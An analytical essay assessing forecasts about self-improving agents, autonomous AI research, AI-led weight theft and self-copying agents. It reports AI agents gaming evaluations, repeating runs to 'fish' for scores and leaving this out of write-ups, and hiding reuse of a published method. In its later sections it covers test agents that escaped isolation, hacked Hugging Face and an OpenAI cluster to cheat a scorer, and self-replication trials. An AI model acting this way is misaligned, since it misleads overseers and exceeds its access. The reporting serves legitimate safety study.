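
### What better tools did for GLM-5.1

Benaich's own example of improvement without new weights is *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The study tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs in open-source software. The minimal harness had no retries or checks. The full harness compressed the context, retried failed tool calls, checked the model's work and could return to an earlier state. Over two runs in each condition, the success rate of GLM-5.1, a Chinese open-weight model, rose from 52.5% with the minimal harness to 65.5% with the full one.

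The 13-point gain cut the failure rate by only 27%, from 47.5% to 34.5%. Halving it would have required a success rate of about 76%. The other two models, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6, gained 8.5 points each, which cut their failure rates by 19% and 18%.

The study also involved no learning. The researchers designed all three harnesses, and the agents kept nothing from one task to the next. The study shows that a model can perform better without any change to its weights, but it did not test whether an agent could discover such improvements itself.

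Newer models may gain less from changes to the harness. In the SWE-Bench Pro V2 experiment, changing the harness barely affected the accuracy of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, though a third model, Inkling, lost 5.8 to 7.5 points in one harness. This is consistent with the results from Zhang and colleagues, who started from a deliberately bare setup. An agent that starts the month badly configured could halve its failures much more easily than one that starts with good tools.

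### Agents that learned from their own work

The study closest to the prediction is *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026), from Apple and the University of California, San Diego. The researchers gave a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, sequences of related tasks in four settings: 22 bugs in one software project, 21 file-handling jobs in simulated apps (AppWorld), 22 measurements in a simulated laboratory (ScienceWorld) and 44 faulty database queries. The agent tried each task 16 times. The researchers scored those attempts before the agent could learn from them, so every score measured performance on a new task. They repeated the procedure with five different task orders.

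Showing the model its past attempts, with its weights frozen, raised average success from 28.8% to 49.4%. Training an adapter as well raised it to 51.6%. The average failure rate therefore fell by 29% with the first method and 32% with both, but results varied widely across the four settings.

| Setting | Failures without learning | With past attempts | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 42.3% | 21.8% | 48% |
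| ScienceWorld | 84.4% | 46.8% | 45% |
| Software project | 86.6% | 60.6% | 30% |
| Database queries | 71.5% | 67.3% | 6% |

In ScienceWorld, adding weight updates cut the failure rate to 41.9%, a drop of just over half. The prediction's grade could therefore depend on whether weight updates count as an upgrade.

The agent improved mainly because it stopped relearning how its environment worked. In AppWorld, it almost stopped looking up how to use the apps. Skipping steps helped less with the databases, where the agent increasingly submitted repairs without first running a query to check them. Updating the agent's weights restored much of that checking.

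These figures may understate how much the agent had improved by the end, because they average over the whole sequence, including early tasks when it had little experience. But they overstate the improvement to expect from a month of work for a customer, because the agent had 16 attempts at every task and an automatic verdict on each, which few customers would provide. The table also uses the best of four rules for choosing past attempts in each setting.

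Asawa and colleagues tested stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, in six fields from sales forecasting to poker. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that an agent achieves:

Normalised gain = (score with memory − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

If the score is a success rate, this equals the share of failures removed, and halving the failures would give 50%. The best system overall, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with access to its full history, reached 25.4%. Several tasks are scored on profit or queries saved instead of success, so the comparison with the prediction is rough. In sales forecasting alone, the programming agent Claude Code reached 65.1%.

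Elaborate memory systems did worse than simply keeping the history. One that maintained a "playbook" of lessons gained 8.6% and cost the most to run. When the researchers renamed tables and changed formats halfway through the database task, agents often kept relying on lessons that no longer applied.

Tablan and colleagues, who work for a company that sells agent memory, got a larger improvement on repeated work. Claude Sonnet 5 handled 97 banking requests four times each and received the correct solution after every failure. It completed 26 on the first try and 48 on the fourth, cutting failures by 31%. But its notes did not help with new requests. On the first try it did about as well as an agent with no memory, even though the notes, which were empty at the start of that round, held lessons from most of the other requests by the end. The researchers suspect that the tasks had too little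 in common.

Agents can also rewrite their own harnesses. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol raised its average score on five tests from 55.7% to 60.6%, an 11% cut in failures. On four tests not used in the rewriting, the paper reports only that scores did not drop. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) reports a gain of 0.049 for Kimi K3 on 72 held-out planning tasks. The agent needed fewer than half as many steps, so the new harness reduced the agent's work more than its failures.

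### What would make a vendor's claim credible

The evidence will mostly have to come from companies that sell agents or memory for them, since they and their customers hold the records of real work. Some already publish numbers that appear to exceed the threshold. Anthropic's page on memory says that Rakuten's agents cut "first-pass errors by 97%". In Anthropic's *Inside Rakuten’s plan to turn every employee into a builder*, a Rakuten manager gives the same percentage for "initial critical errors" in a pilot, and says the agents avoid mistakes they have already seen. Neither page gives the number of tasks, the length of the pilot or the model version. The claim may be accurate, but it covers only certain errors and known mistakes, so it doesn't show that the agents' overall failure rate on new tasks halved, as the prediction requires.

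Anthropic also reports that Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, saw completion rates rise about sixfold in its tests of dreaming. The change in failures can't be calculated without the starting rate. A rise from 5% to 30% would cut failures by 26%, while a rise from 10% to 60% would cut them by 56%.

A credible claim would include the number of tasks and failures at both dates, the model version and a definition of failure chosen before the month began. It would also include results from a copy of the agent without memory, and cover every customer in the trial so the vendor could not pick the best one. Zhang and colleagues propose a "harness card" that discloses an agent's tools, memory and checks. Comparing cards from the start and end of the month would show what had changed. Ideally, an outside group would choose the tasks and judge the results.

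A vendor will very probably announce by October 2027 that an agent has halved its errors through experience. A test that meets these conditions is much less likely, perhaps a one in four chance, although work as repetitive as AppWorld's could produce one. If the only evidence is an announcement like Rakuten's, a grade of "partial" would be right.

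## An autonomous AI team that beats human-led research

The State of AI Report 2026 predicts that an autonomous AI team will beat "human-led model research on equal time and compute" while setting its own agenda. Model research here means research on how to build and train AI models. Agents have already matched or beaten human researchers on a few narrow problems scored by a fixed measure, but they do much worse when they have to find the central idea themselves. No published trial yet meets all of the prediction's conditions.

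### What the conditions require

An autonomous team still needs people to keep its machines running, so a contest has to distinguish technical repairs from feedback on the research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) stepped in three times while testing agents on unpublished research questions. They fixed a software bug, gave the agents an extra 24 hours and asked them to rewrite unclear papers. In a contest, the bug fix would be harmless, but extra time for one side would be unfair, and asking for clearer writing would be feedback on the work.

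The rival "human-led" team can also use AI. Researchers at the leading labs now direct agents all day. By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 working days for every day that a person worked, according to 龙's *OpenAI首度公布“内部RSI进展”*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's figures. The prediction therefore requires agents working without human direction to outperform people who direct similar agents.

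"Equal time" could mean calendar time or working hours. An agent can work 168 hours a week and a researcher works about 40, so an AI team limited to the same working hours would have to finish in roughly a quarter of the calendar time. Calendar time is the more natural reading because labs compete to get results first and the human-led team's agents can also work overnight.

Compute should include the chips that run both the agents and the experiments. Otherwise the AI team could run a thousand agents without using any of its compute budget. The human-led team's agents would also count against its budget, but its researchers' own thinking would not. That gives the human-led team an advantage, which seems to be the intent of the prediction.

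### A common yardstick for separate agendas

The choice of agenda is the hardest condition to combine with the others. Suppose the AI team spends a month making models use less memory, while its rivals make them learn from fewer examples. If both succeed, nobody can say which team won, because their results have no common scale.

Experts could decide which advance matters more, but their verdicts vary. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of them, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. Developers can also submit many papers and announce only the successes. The AI system AI Scientist-v2 had three papers reviewed for a conference workshop in 2025. One scored above the acceptance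 threshold, and the State of AI Report counted a 2024 prediction as correct because of it.

A shared score would make the comparison easy, but it would also decide much of the AI team's research agenda in advance. The State of AI Report made this point in its criteria for the 2025 prediction about scientific discovery, which it later graded as partial. Under those criteria, an agent that "optimizes a predefined benchmark has not chosen a scientific question", so a win on a fixed benchmark would not be enough.

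A fair contest could give both teams one broad goal and a final test, and leave everything else to them. For example, an organiser could ask for the best recipe for training a small language model with a fixed amount of computing power. Each team would get the same starting code, 30 days and 20,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour's use of one AI chip) to cover both experiments and agents. The teams would know that the test covers reasoning, programming and factual knowledge, but they would not see its questions. At the end, the organiser would train a model from each recipe and score both on the test.

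Because the test is hidden, the teams have to set their own research agenda. An agent can't keep making small changes to raise a score it never sees. It has to decide what to measure, which of the model's weaknesses matter and when to drop a line of work, and Benaich wants the contest to test these judgements. People would still choose the broad goal for both sides, much as a lab's managers do for its researchers.

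The organiser should also repeat the contest with different teams. If the two sides were equally good, the AI team would win a single contest half the time but win five out of five only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). The organiser should then test the winning recipes on a larger model, because improvements found on small models often disappear at scale.

OpenRSI, a project with partners at several American universities, is building something similar. Its preview describes tasks in which agents try to improve on published human recipes for developing models, and fixed programs check the results. One task allows 18,432 hours of Nvidia H100 time per run, which would cost about $46,000 at an assumed $2.50 an hour. The agents are compared with a recipe that people have already finished, so OpenRSI would need to add live human-led teams to settle the prediction.

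### Agents against human records

Autoresearch, a small program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, has an agent edit the training code of a small model, run a five-minute experiment, keep the change if the result improves and start again. The agent could run almost 100 experiments in an eight-hour night on a single GPU. It works autonomously, but Karpathy's program supplies the score to improve, the starting code and the length of each experiment, and the agent doesn't compete with a human team. Benaich calls this a useful part of research and notes that sustained, fully autonomous self-improvement has yet to be demonstrated.

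The AI company Prime Intellect ran a much larger version with a human benchmark. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs with 18 models on the nanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Each run had eight powerful GPUs and no internet access. The agents started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, and the best human entry needed 2,600. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726:

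Share of the gap closed = (3,290 − 2,726) ÷ (3,290 − 2,600) = 564 ÷ 690 = 82%

Claude Opus 5 came second with 54%. Fable 5 closed 41% of the gap in one day, and took almost nine days and about 1,670 GPU-hours to reach 82%. The human entry came from an open competition in which people can build on one another's work, so the humans and the AI did not have equal time or compute.

No run produced a fundamentally new method. Almost all the models found the same good ideas, but the best models differed in how they tested them. Weaker models dropped an idea after one bad result, or mistook their own programming errors for evidence against it. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments and retried failed ideas after the rest of the recipe had changed. Fable 5 also tried pairs of changes that were harmful separately but helpful together. This is a modest form of research taste, and it helped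 even though the goal was fixed.

Agents have clearly beaten people in Anthropic's work on "automated alignment researchers". Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. According to Tokenfeed's *Claude crushed an alignment benchmark then flopped in the real world*, Anthropic gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 their own workspaces and a shared forum. They had to find better ways for a weak model to teach a stronger one, a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score measures how much of the stronger model's potential the weak teacher brings out:

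Performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (student's potential score − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher answers 60% of questions correctly and the student could reach 80% with perfect teaching. Human researchers reached a result of 0.23 after seven days, which would put the student at 64.6%. The Claude agents reached 0.97 in five more days, which would put the student at 79.4%.

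That is a large win over people in a similar number of days, but the human result was a baseline, not the work of a rival team with the same resources. The agents could choose their methods but not the problem, and they repeatedly tried to game the evaluation. Most importantly, all the experiments used small models with 0.5 or 4 billion parameters, and the benefit vanished when Anthropic applied the best method to its own production model. A contest without a trial at larger scale would not have revealed this.

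*Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar mixture of skill and rule-bending. The task was to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy as quickly as possible on one GPU. According to the title, Fable 5 reached the state of the art and also gamed the specification, exploiting the wording of the task instead of doing what the testers wanted.

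### When agents have to find the idea

Epoch AI tested whether AI agents could invent a training method as good as a recent human one. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 for a new method of post-training, the stage that refines a model after it has learned from a large body of text. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and had to come up with ideas, program them, run the experiments and decide when to stop.

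The method they had to match came from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), a paper neither model had seen. When a model practises programming, its developers usually tell it only whether each attempt succeeded. But a failed program often produces an error message that shows what went wrong. The human researchers had the model act as its own teacher, turning these messages into detailed lessons.

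On a generous count, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement, but it made training much slower. Owen and Bye credited Sol with 15% after comparing the two methods at similar training times and excluding gains that fell outside the task. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. The difference between 35% and 15% shows why the prediction is right to specify equal time, since a slow method can otherwise look much better than it is.

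Both agents made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs until random variation produced a good score. Fable 5 described this in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's omitted them. A fair contest needs a rule like the one in Prime Intellect's speedrun, which made this trick almost useless by requiring agents to train each record attempt eight times from fixed starting points and submit the average.

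The human paper was probably in the training data of models released later, but they still did not match it. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the published method, without disclosing this. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but stopped after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both still bottlenecks.

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents more freedom. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on the personalities that language models adopt and the other on detecting when data no longer resemble a model's training data. Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 to run the agents and extra credit for GPUs. The researchers who had spent months on the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

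The agents had little trouble with the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the study, nine of the eleven coauthors who answered a survey had expected them to get stuck in errors they could not fix. Their weakness was judgement. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, based on small tests, and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. When AI reviewers criticised a draft, the agents added caveats instead of changing direction.

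The human authors knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approaches. But the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds either, and raised many of the same objections. Bias is therefore unlikely to explain the low scores, although a reviewer that rejects everything would have given the same verdicts. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures.

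More recent models still have some of these weaknesses. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempt. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) describes a benchmark closer to the agenda condition, because agents design their own experiments and measures of success. Five models attempted 25 research challenges with 12 hours and H100 chips, and all five fell short of the target.

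The table compares the main trials with the prediction's conditions. In every trial, the agents did the research with little or no human help.

| Trial | Human comparison | Equal time and compute | What the agents chose | Did they win? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch | None | Not applicable | Changes to the code | No contest |
| Prime Intellect | Best entry in a public competition | No | Methods for one narrow task | No, 82% of the way |
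| Anthropic's alignment agents | Researchers' result after seven days | Similar number of days | Methods for one problem | Yes, on small models |
| Owen and Bye | A published method | No | The idea and the experiments | No, 15% at best |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Two unpublished papers | No, six days against months | The approach to a set question | No |

### What the labs report about themselves

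The labs' own figures measure how much research AI does, not whether it would do better alone. Anthropic, which publishes the best-known index, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's measured research and development work on models in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Researchers set the tasks and supervised the work, so it meets neither the autonomy condition nor the agenda condition, and the index includes no comparison with a human-led team. The estimate also relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

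Anthropic also says that people now make only a single-digit percentage of "directional decisions", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. That doesn't necessarily mean people have stopped leading the research, because decisions differ in importance. A researcher who chooses a project and lets Claude decide the next 99 steps has made 1% of the decisions but set the whole agenda.

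Staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and estimated that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this. If the estimate is right, AI makes human-led research much faster, which raises the standard that an autonomous team would have to beat.

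OpenAI has the clearest timetable. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. Deciding what to work on makes up only a small share of the text its agents produce, according to 龙's report, although a good decision can take very few words. OpenAI hopes to have a full automated researcher by March 2028, about five months after the prediction's probable deadline, and even that system would work under human supervision.

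The agents' performance was still uneven in a later set of OpenAI figures. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and scored 79% on checking training runs, but failed 75% of complex programming tasks on the software that runs trained models. OpenAI also let GPT-5.6 Sol post-train a smaller model, Luna, from a loosely worded request. Kirgis and colleagues note that the company said this had saved its researchers several weeks. That autonomy is impressive, but no human team did the same job for comparison.

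### The chances by October 2027

The best reason to expect success is how quickly agents are improving. On Prime Intellect's speedrun, GPT-5.5 closed 8% of the gap to the human record and GPT-5.6 Sol closed 36%. Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote the two rejected papers, closed 39%, and Fable 5 closed 82%. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by other METR researchers (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports the same trend and adds that these abilities are becoming harder to measure. Agents will have most of another year to improve before the prediction is graded.

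Existing trials may also understate how well the agents would do in a real contest. Epoch compared them with one published method that had worked, and researchers publish far fewer of their failures. If ten human-led teams had used 3,000 GPU-hours on the same problem, several would probably have found nothing useful. An AI team would only have to beat its human-led opponent, whose result might fall short of the season's best paper.

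But better models also help the human-led team, so the AI team gains an advantage only when human direction stops being useful. In chess, people using programs could beat programs playing alone in the mid-2000s, but today a person can add almost nothing to the best ones. Research gives less immediate feedback than chess, and the trials by Epoch and by Kirgis and colleagues suggest that direction is where people still help most.

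Someone also has to run the contest. Labs have the agents, chips and researchers, but they keep their most valuable methods secret. Anthropic said it had edited METR's report to remove information that could help other developers. A university group could publish everything, but it would have to find enough computing power and persuade several good researchers to spend a month competing. A 30-day contest would have to start by about July 2027 to leave time for checking and publication.

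Agents may well be capable of winning such a contest by the deadline, but there is perhaps only a one-in-six chance that somebody holds one on equal terms, the AI team wins and the results come out in time. A lab is much more likely to announce that its agents beat its researchers on a single benchmark, as Anthropic's agents had already done before the prediction was made. A new result of that kind would deserve a partial, because people would have chosen the question, though the State of AI Report might grade it more generously, judging by the hit it gave for Kimi K3.

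## Stolen model weights and an agent that copies itself

Two of the safety predictions describe incidents that a victim might not notice and would have reasons not to disclose. In one, an AI-led attack steals all the weights of a closed frontier model from a leading lab. In the other, a deployed agent copies itself outside its environment and keeps running after someone shuts down the original. Nobody had publicly reported either event by early December 2026, but AI agents had reached internal systems at Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic, and open-weight models had copied themselves from one computer to another in laboratory tests.

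### What counts as stealing a model

An attack should count as "AI-led" if agents do most of the work of breaking in and taking the weights, even if a person chose the target. The State of AI Report describes the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 as AI-orchestrated, although a state-sponsored group directed it. An attack would not count if the hackers only asked a chatbot to write some of their code.

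Proving whether an agent or a person led an attack could be difficult. Anthropic was able to estimate how much of the espionage campaign its model had carried out because the attackers were using its service. If thieves ran an open-weight model on their own machines, the victim would see only the activity that reached its network, and might not be able to tell an agent from a fast human team with good software.

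The theft must also be complete. A language model passes text through dozens of layers, each working on the output of the one before, so a model missing a tenth of its weights loses far more than a tenth of its ability. A compressed copy, which stores each weight less precisely, is a harder case, but it should count as complete because it has every part and works almost as well as the original. In January 2024 an employee of one of the French company Mistral's early customers leaked a copy of this kind of one of its models.

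Outsiders can sometimes recover a small part of a model without entering the lab. Carlini and colleagues recovered one layer from each of two old OpenAI models for under $20 in queries (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024). If an AI led a similar attack on a current model, the prediction should be scored as partly correct at most.

In distillation, a developer copies a model's behaviour by collecting its answers and training another model to imitate them. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek doing this with OpenAI's models. The second model has its own weights and learns only what the collected answers reveal. Someone who holds the original weights has the model itself and can train away its safeguards, and the owner cannot cut off access. Distillation therefore should not count, even if agents collected every answer.

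Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the three labs that Benaich places at the frontier, clearly count as "leading". A theft from Meta or xAI would probably count too, since the authors accepted Poolside and Reflection as evidence about "a major AI lab" in 2026. An unreleased model should qualify as closed. The prediction doesn't require a human thief, so an agent that sent its own weights out of a lab could fulfil it.

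### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

The best-documented attack by AI agents began in July 2026 as an OpenAI test of how well its models could attack software. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to see the full extent of their abilities. It meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but they got around both restrictions. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible.

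Two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

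The agents were trying to cheat on their test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents could already produce the required answers dishonestly, but they expected an automated scorer to check how they had found them, so they tried to learn more about the scorer from material at Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the effort could not have improved their results.

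According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, its agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers between 11 and 13 July. They obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. No person directed the attack, so it was AI-led on any reading. However, Hugging Face mainly hosts other people's models and is not a leading developer of closed ones. OpenAI also does not list any closed frontier model among what the agents took.

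A less famous part of the incident came closer to the prediction because this time the victim was a leading lab. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to a research cluster inside OpenAI, along with credentials for other internal services. OpenAI's account of the intrusion doesn't mention any copying of weights, but outsiders have little evidence to check it against. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI validate its main findings, while the review by Wijk and colleagues covered events only up to 13 July and excluded the extent of the security compromise.

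### An intrusion at Anthropic and campaigns by people

In October 2026, researchers at the security start-up Cathedral announced that their AI agents had broken into Anthropic's business systems in under twelve hours. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports that the agents got in through third-party software and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but denied that the agents had reached model weights, source code or conversations. It also accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its reward programme for reporting flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

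This attack meets the conditions that the Hugging Face incident doesn't. Agents carried it out against a leading lab, but they entered the part of the company that handles pay and customers. Access to an office network doesn't necessarily give an attacker a route to the weights.

Real attackers carried out the 2025 espionage campaign, but their targets were spread across technology, finance, chemicals and government. Only some of the intrusions succeeded, and the model's false findings limited the damage. Anthropic had described another case that August, in which a criminal used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. Neither disclosure mentions the theft of a frontier model.

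| Case | Led by AI | Victim a leading lab | Complete closed weights taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Yes | No | None reported |
| OpenAI's agents in its own cluster, July 2026 | Yes | Yes | None reported |
| Cathedral's agents at Anthropic, 2026 | Yes | Yes | No, according to Anthropic |
| Espionage with Claude Code, 2025 | Mostly | Not reported | None reported |
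| Leak of Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | No | Yes | Yes, though Meta had shared them with researchers |

The last row shows that people have leaked weights without AI. Meta gave LLaMA to approved researchers in February 2023, and the files were circulating online about a week later. The Mistral leak also came from somebody with legitimate access. If an OpenAI employee stole a model's weights, that would be far more serious than the Cathedral intrusion but would not fulfil the prediction.

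### How labs protect the weights

The size of a frontier model gives its owner some protection. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Copying it at 10 megabytes a second would take about 28 hours. If the lab limits the flow of data out of its protected systems to 100 kilobytes a second, copying it would take about 116 days, which gives the lab much longer to notice. OpenAI's agents downloaded one private file of 731 megabytes from Hugging Face, and a terabyte is nearly 1,400 times as large.

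Anthropic announced limits of this kind in May 2025, when it tightened its security for the release of Claude Opus 4. It described more than 100 security controls but did not claim in its policy that they would stop the best-resourced state attackers. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, had already set out five levels of security and concluded that protecting weights from the most capable states would require much more investment.

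OpenAI promised stricter control of access to weights after the Hugging Face incident. It moved the research model's checkpoints (saved versions of its weights) into restricted storage, removed the available copies from their old locations and began changing the encryption keys. The company reported that it had locked down the model family by 23 July, but on 29 July it shut down one more checkpoint it had since found. A lab can need several days to find every version of its own model in use, even when it is searching for them.

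These are the labs' own accounts of their defences, and outsiders can test few of them. Cathedral's intrusion is some evidence in Anthropic's favour, since not even Anthropic's critics announced that the weights had been reached. But the agents had less than twelve hours, and nobody has said they were looking for a model.

### What a lab has to disclose

A lab whose model weights were stolen would have to tell some authorities but might not have to tell the public. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office. Theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A quiet theft by a foreign government would probably not meet that condition by October 2027. The office keeps individual reports confidential and publishes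 anonymous annual summaries. New York's RAISE Act will add a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents from January 2027.

The European Union asks for more. Under its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, a company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model. This expressly includes the removal of weights by an attacker or by the model itself. Companies send these reports to the EU's AI Office, so Benaich would see one only if somebody published or leaked it.

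US securities law has the rule most likely to produce a public document about a theft. Listed companies, including Google's parent company, Alphabet, must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The loss of a Gemini model would surely be material. But the US attorney general can delay disclosure on grounds of national security or public safety, and the theft of a frontier model is an obvious candidate for delay.

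After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI published more detail than any rule required, as the technology newsletter Platformer pointed out.

### What an agent would have to copy

The prediction about self-copying depends on what an agent is. Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service agent. The agent's program, instructions and notes about past customers are stored on the shop's server, while the model that writes its replies runs in a lab's data centre. When a customer writes, the program sends the message to the lab's model and receives a reply.

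If this agent copied its program, notes and access key to a rented server, the copy could go on answering customers with the same memory and model after the shop switched off the original. It would stop as soon as the lab cancelled the key. To keep running after that, it would also need the model's weights, which an agent cannot read when it calls a closed model over the internet.

Researchers usually use the stricter standard. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, define copying as the transfer of the weights, the harness and the prompt. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) likewise requires the agent to make, without human supervision, a complete, working replica of the weights, the program and the software needed to run them.

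The prediction's wording supports the looser standard. It refers to an agent copying "itself", while the prediction about theft specifies "complete weights", so the omission of weights here seems deliberate. A copy of the shop's program and memory should therefore count if it keeps working. A copied program that switched to a different model would be a weaker case, because its decisions would no longer come from the same source. An agent that trained a successor would also be a weaker case. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) explores that approach with very small models, of up to 1.2 million parameters, which have to write the code and training material for their own successors.

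The looser standard also needs a limit, because companies routinely move programs between servers and start extra copies when demand rises, which nobody would call an escape. "Outside its environment" should mean a place where the agent's operator had not authorised it to run. Even then, a criminal could fulfil the prediction by instructing an agent to spread across other people's computers, because the wording does not require the agent to act on its own initiative.

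"Deployed" should mean that the agent was doing real work, for a customer or inside a lab. The agents that attacked Hugging Face fail this condition because OpenAI was testing them. They also fail the copying condition, because OpenAI started all of them and they found and recruited one another instead of making replicas. None of them survived, but on 19 July agents running a different OpenAI model found keys and code left over from the attack and used them to regain administrator access.

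### What tests of self-replication have found

Evaluators first tested the skills separately. Black and colleagues (2025), working with the UK AI Security Institute, built RepliBench, which covers obtaining resources, getting weights out of a system, installing them on new computers and staying in operation. According to Air and colleagues' summary, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a success rate above 50% on 15 of 20 groups of tasks when allowed ten attempts at each. Ten attempts make that threshold much easier to reach, because an agent with a 6.7% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once about half the time (1 − 0.933¹⁰ ≈ 0.5). RepliBench also didn't test whether a model could combine all the skills.

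By the end of 2025, the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the success rate of two leading models on its self-replication tests above 60%. The institute had not seen any model try to replicate spontaneously, and it thought such an attempt was unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

Pan and colleagues (2025) tested complete replication but gave the agent access to the destination. An open-weight model with 32 billion parameters copied itself in 70% of trials. Air and colleagues, at the research group Palisade, did not provide that access. Their agents had to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, move a model's weights and harness onto it and get the new copy to answer requests. The table shows the results for five models. Its last column counts refusals as failures, whereas the paper's headline rates exclude them.

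| Model in control | Weights copied | Working copies | Success without refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 29 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 4 | 13% | 13% |

The highest figure is for Claude Opus 4.6, which could not reach its own weights and installed a Chinese open-weight model instead. This shows that it had the skills to replicate a model, but the copy was not Claude. The Qwen models did replicate themselves.

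Success rates rose quickly. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Opus 4.5, released that November, succeeded in 16%. Opus 4.6 followed three months later. All these models were old by December 2026, so current ones would probably do better.

A copy could also make further copies. After the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on a computer in Canada, it spread without further help to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The last copy was ready to continue when the researchers stopped the experiment. Such chains were unreliable, however. In a separate series with the larger Qwen3.5-122B, success fell from 19% at the first step to 9% at the second and 6% at the third. With one attempt at each step, the chance of completing all three would be about 0.1% (0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06).

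The tests also made replication easier than it would be in the real world. Each target had a single, easy weakness and no defenders, and every destination had a powerful AI chip, which an ordinary hacked server lacks. A frontier model would probably need many such chips. An agent that only copies its program and calls a hosted model needs almost none of this hardware, which is another reason that version of the prediction is more likely to come true.

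### From ability to behaviour

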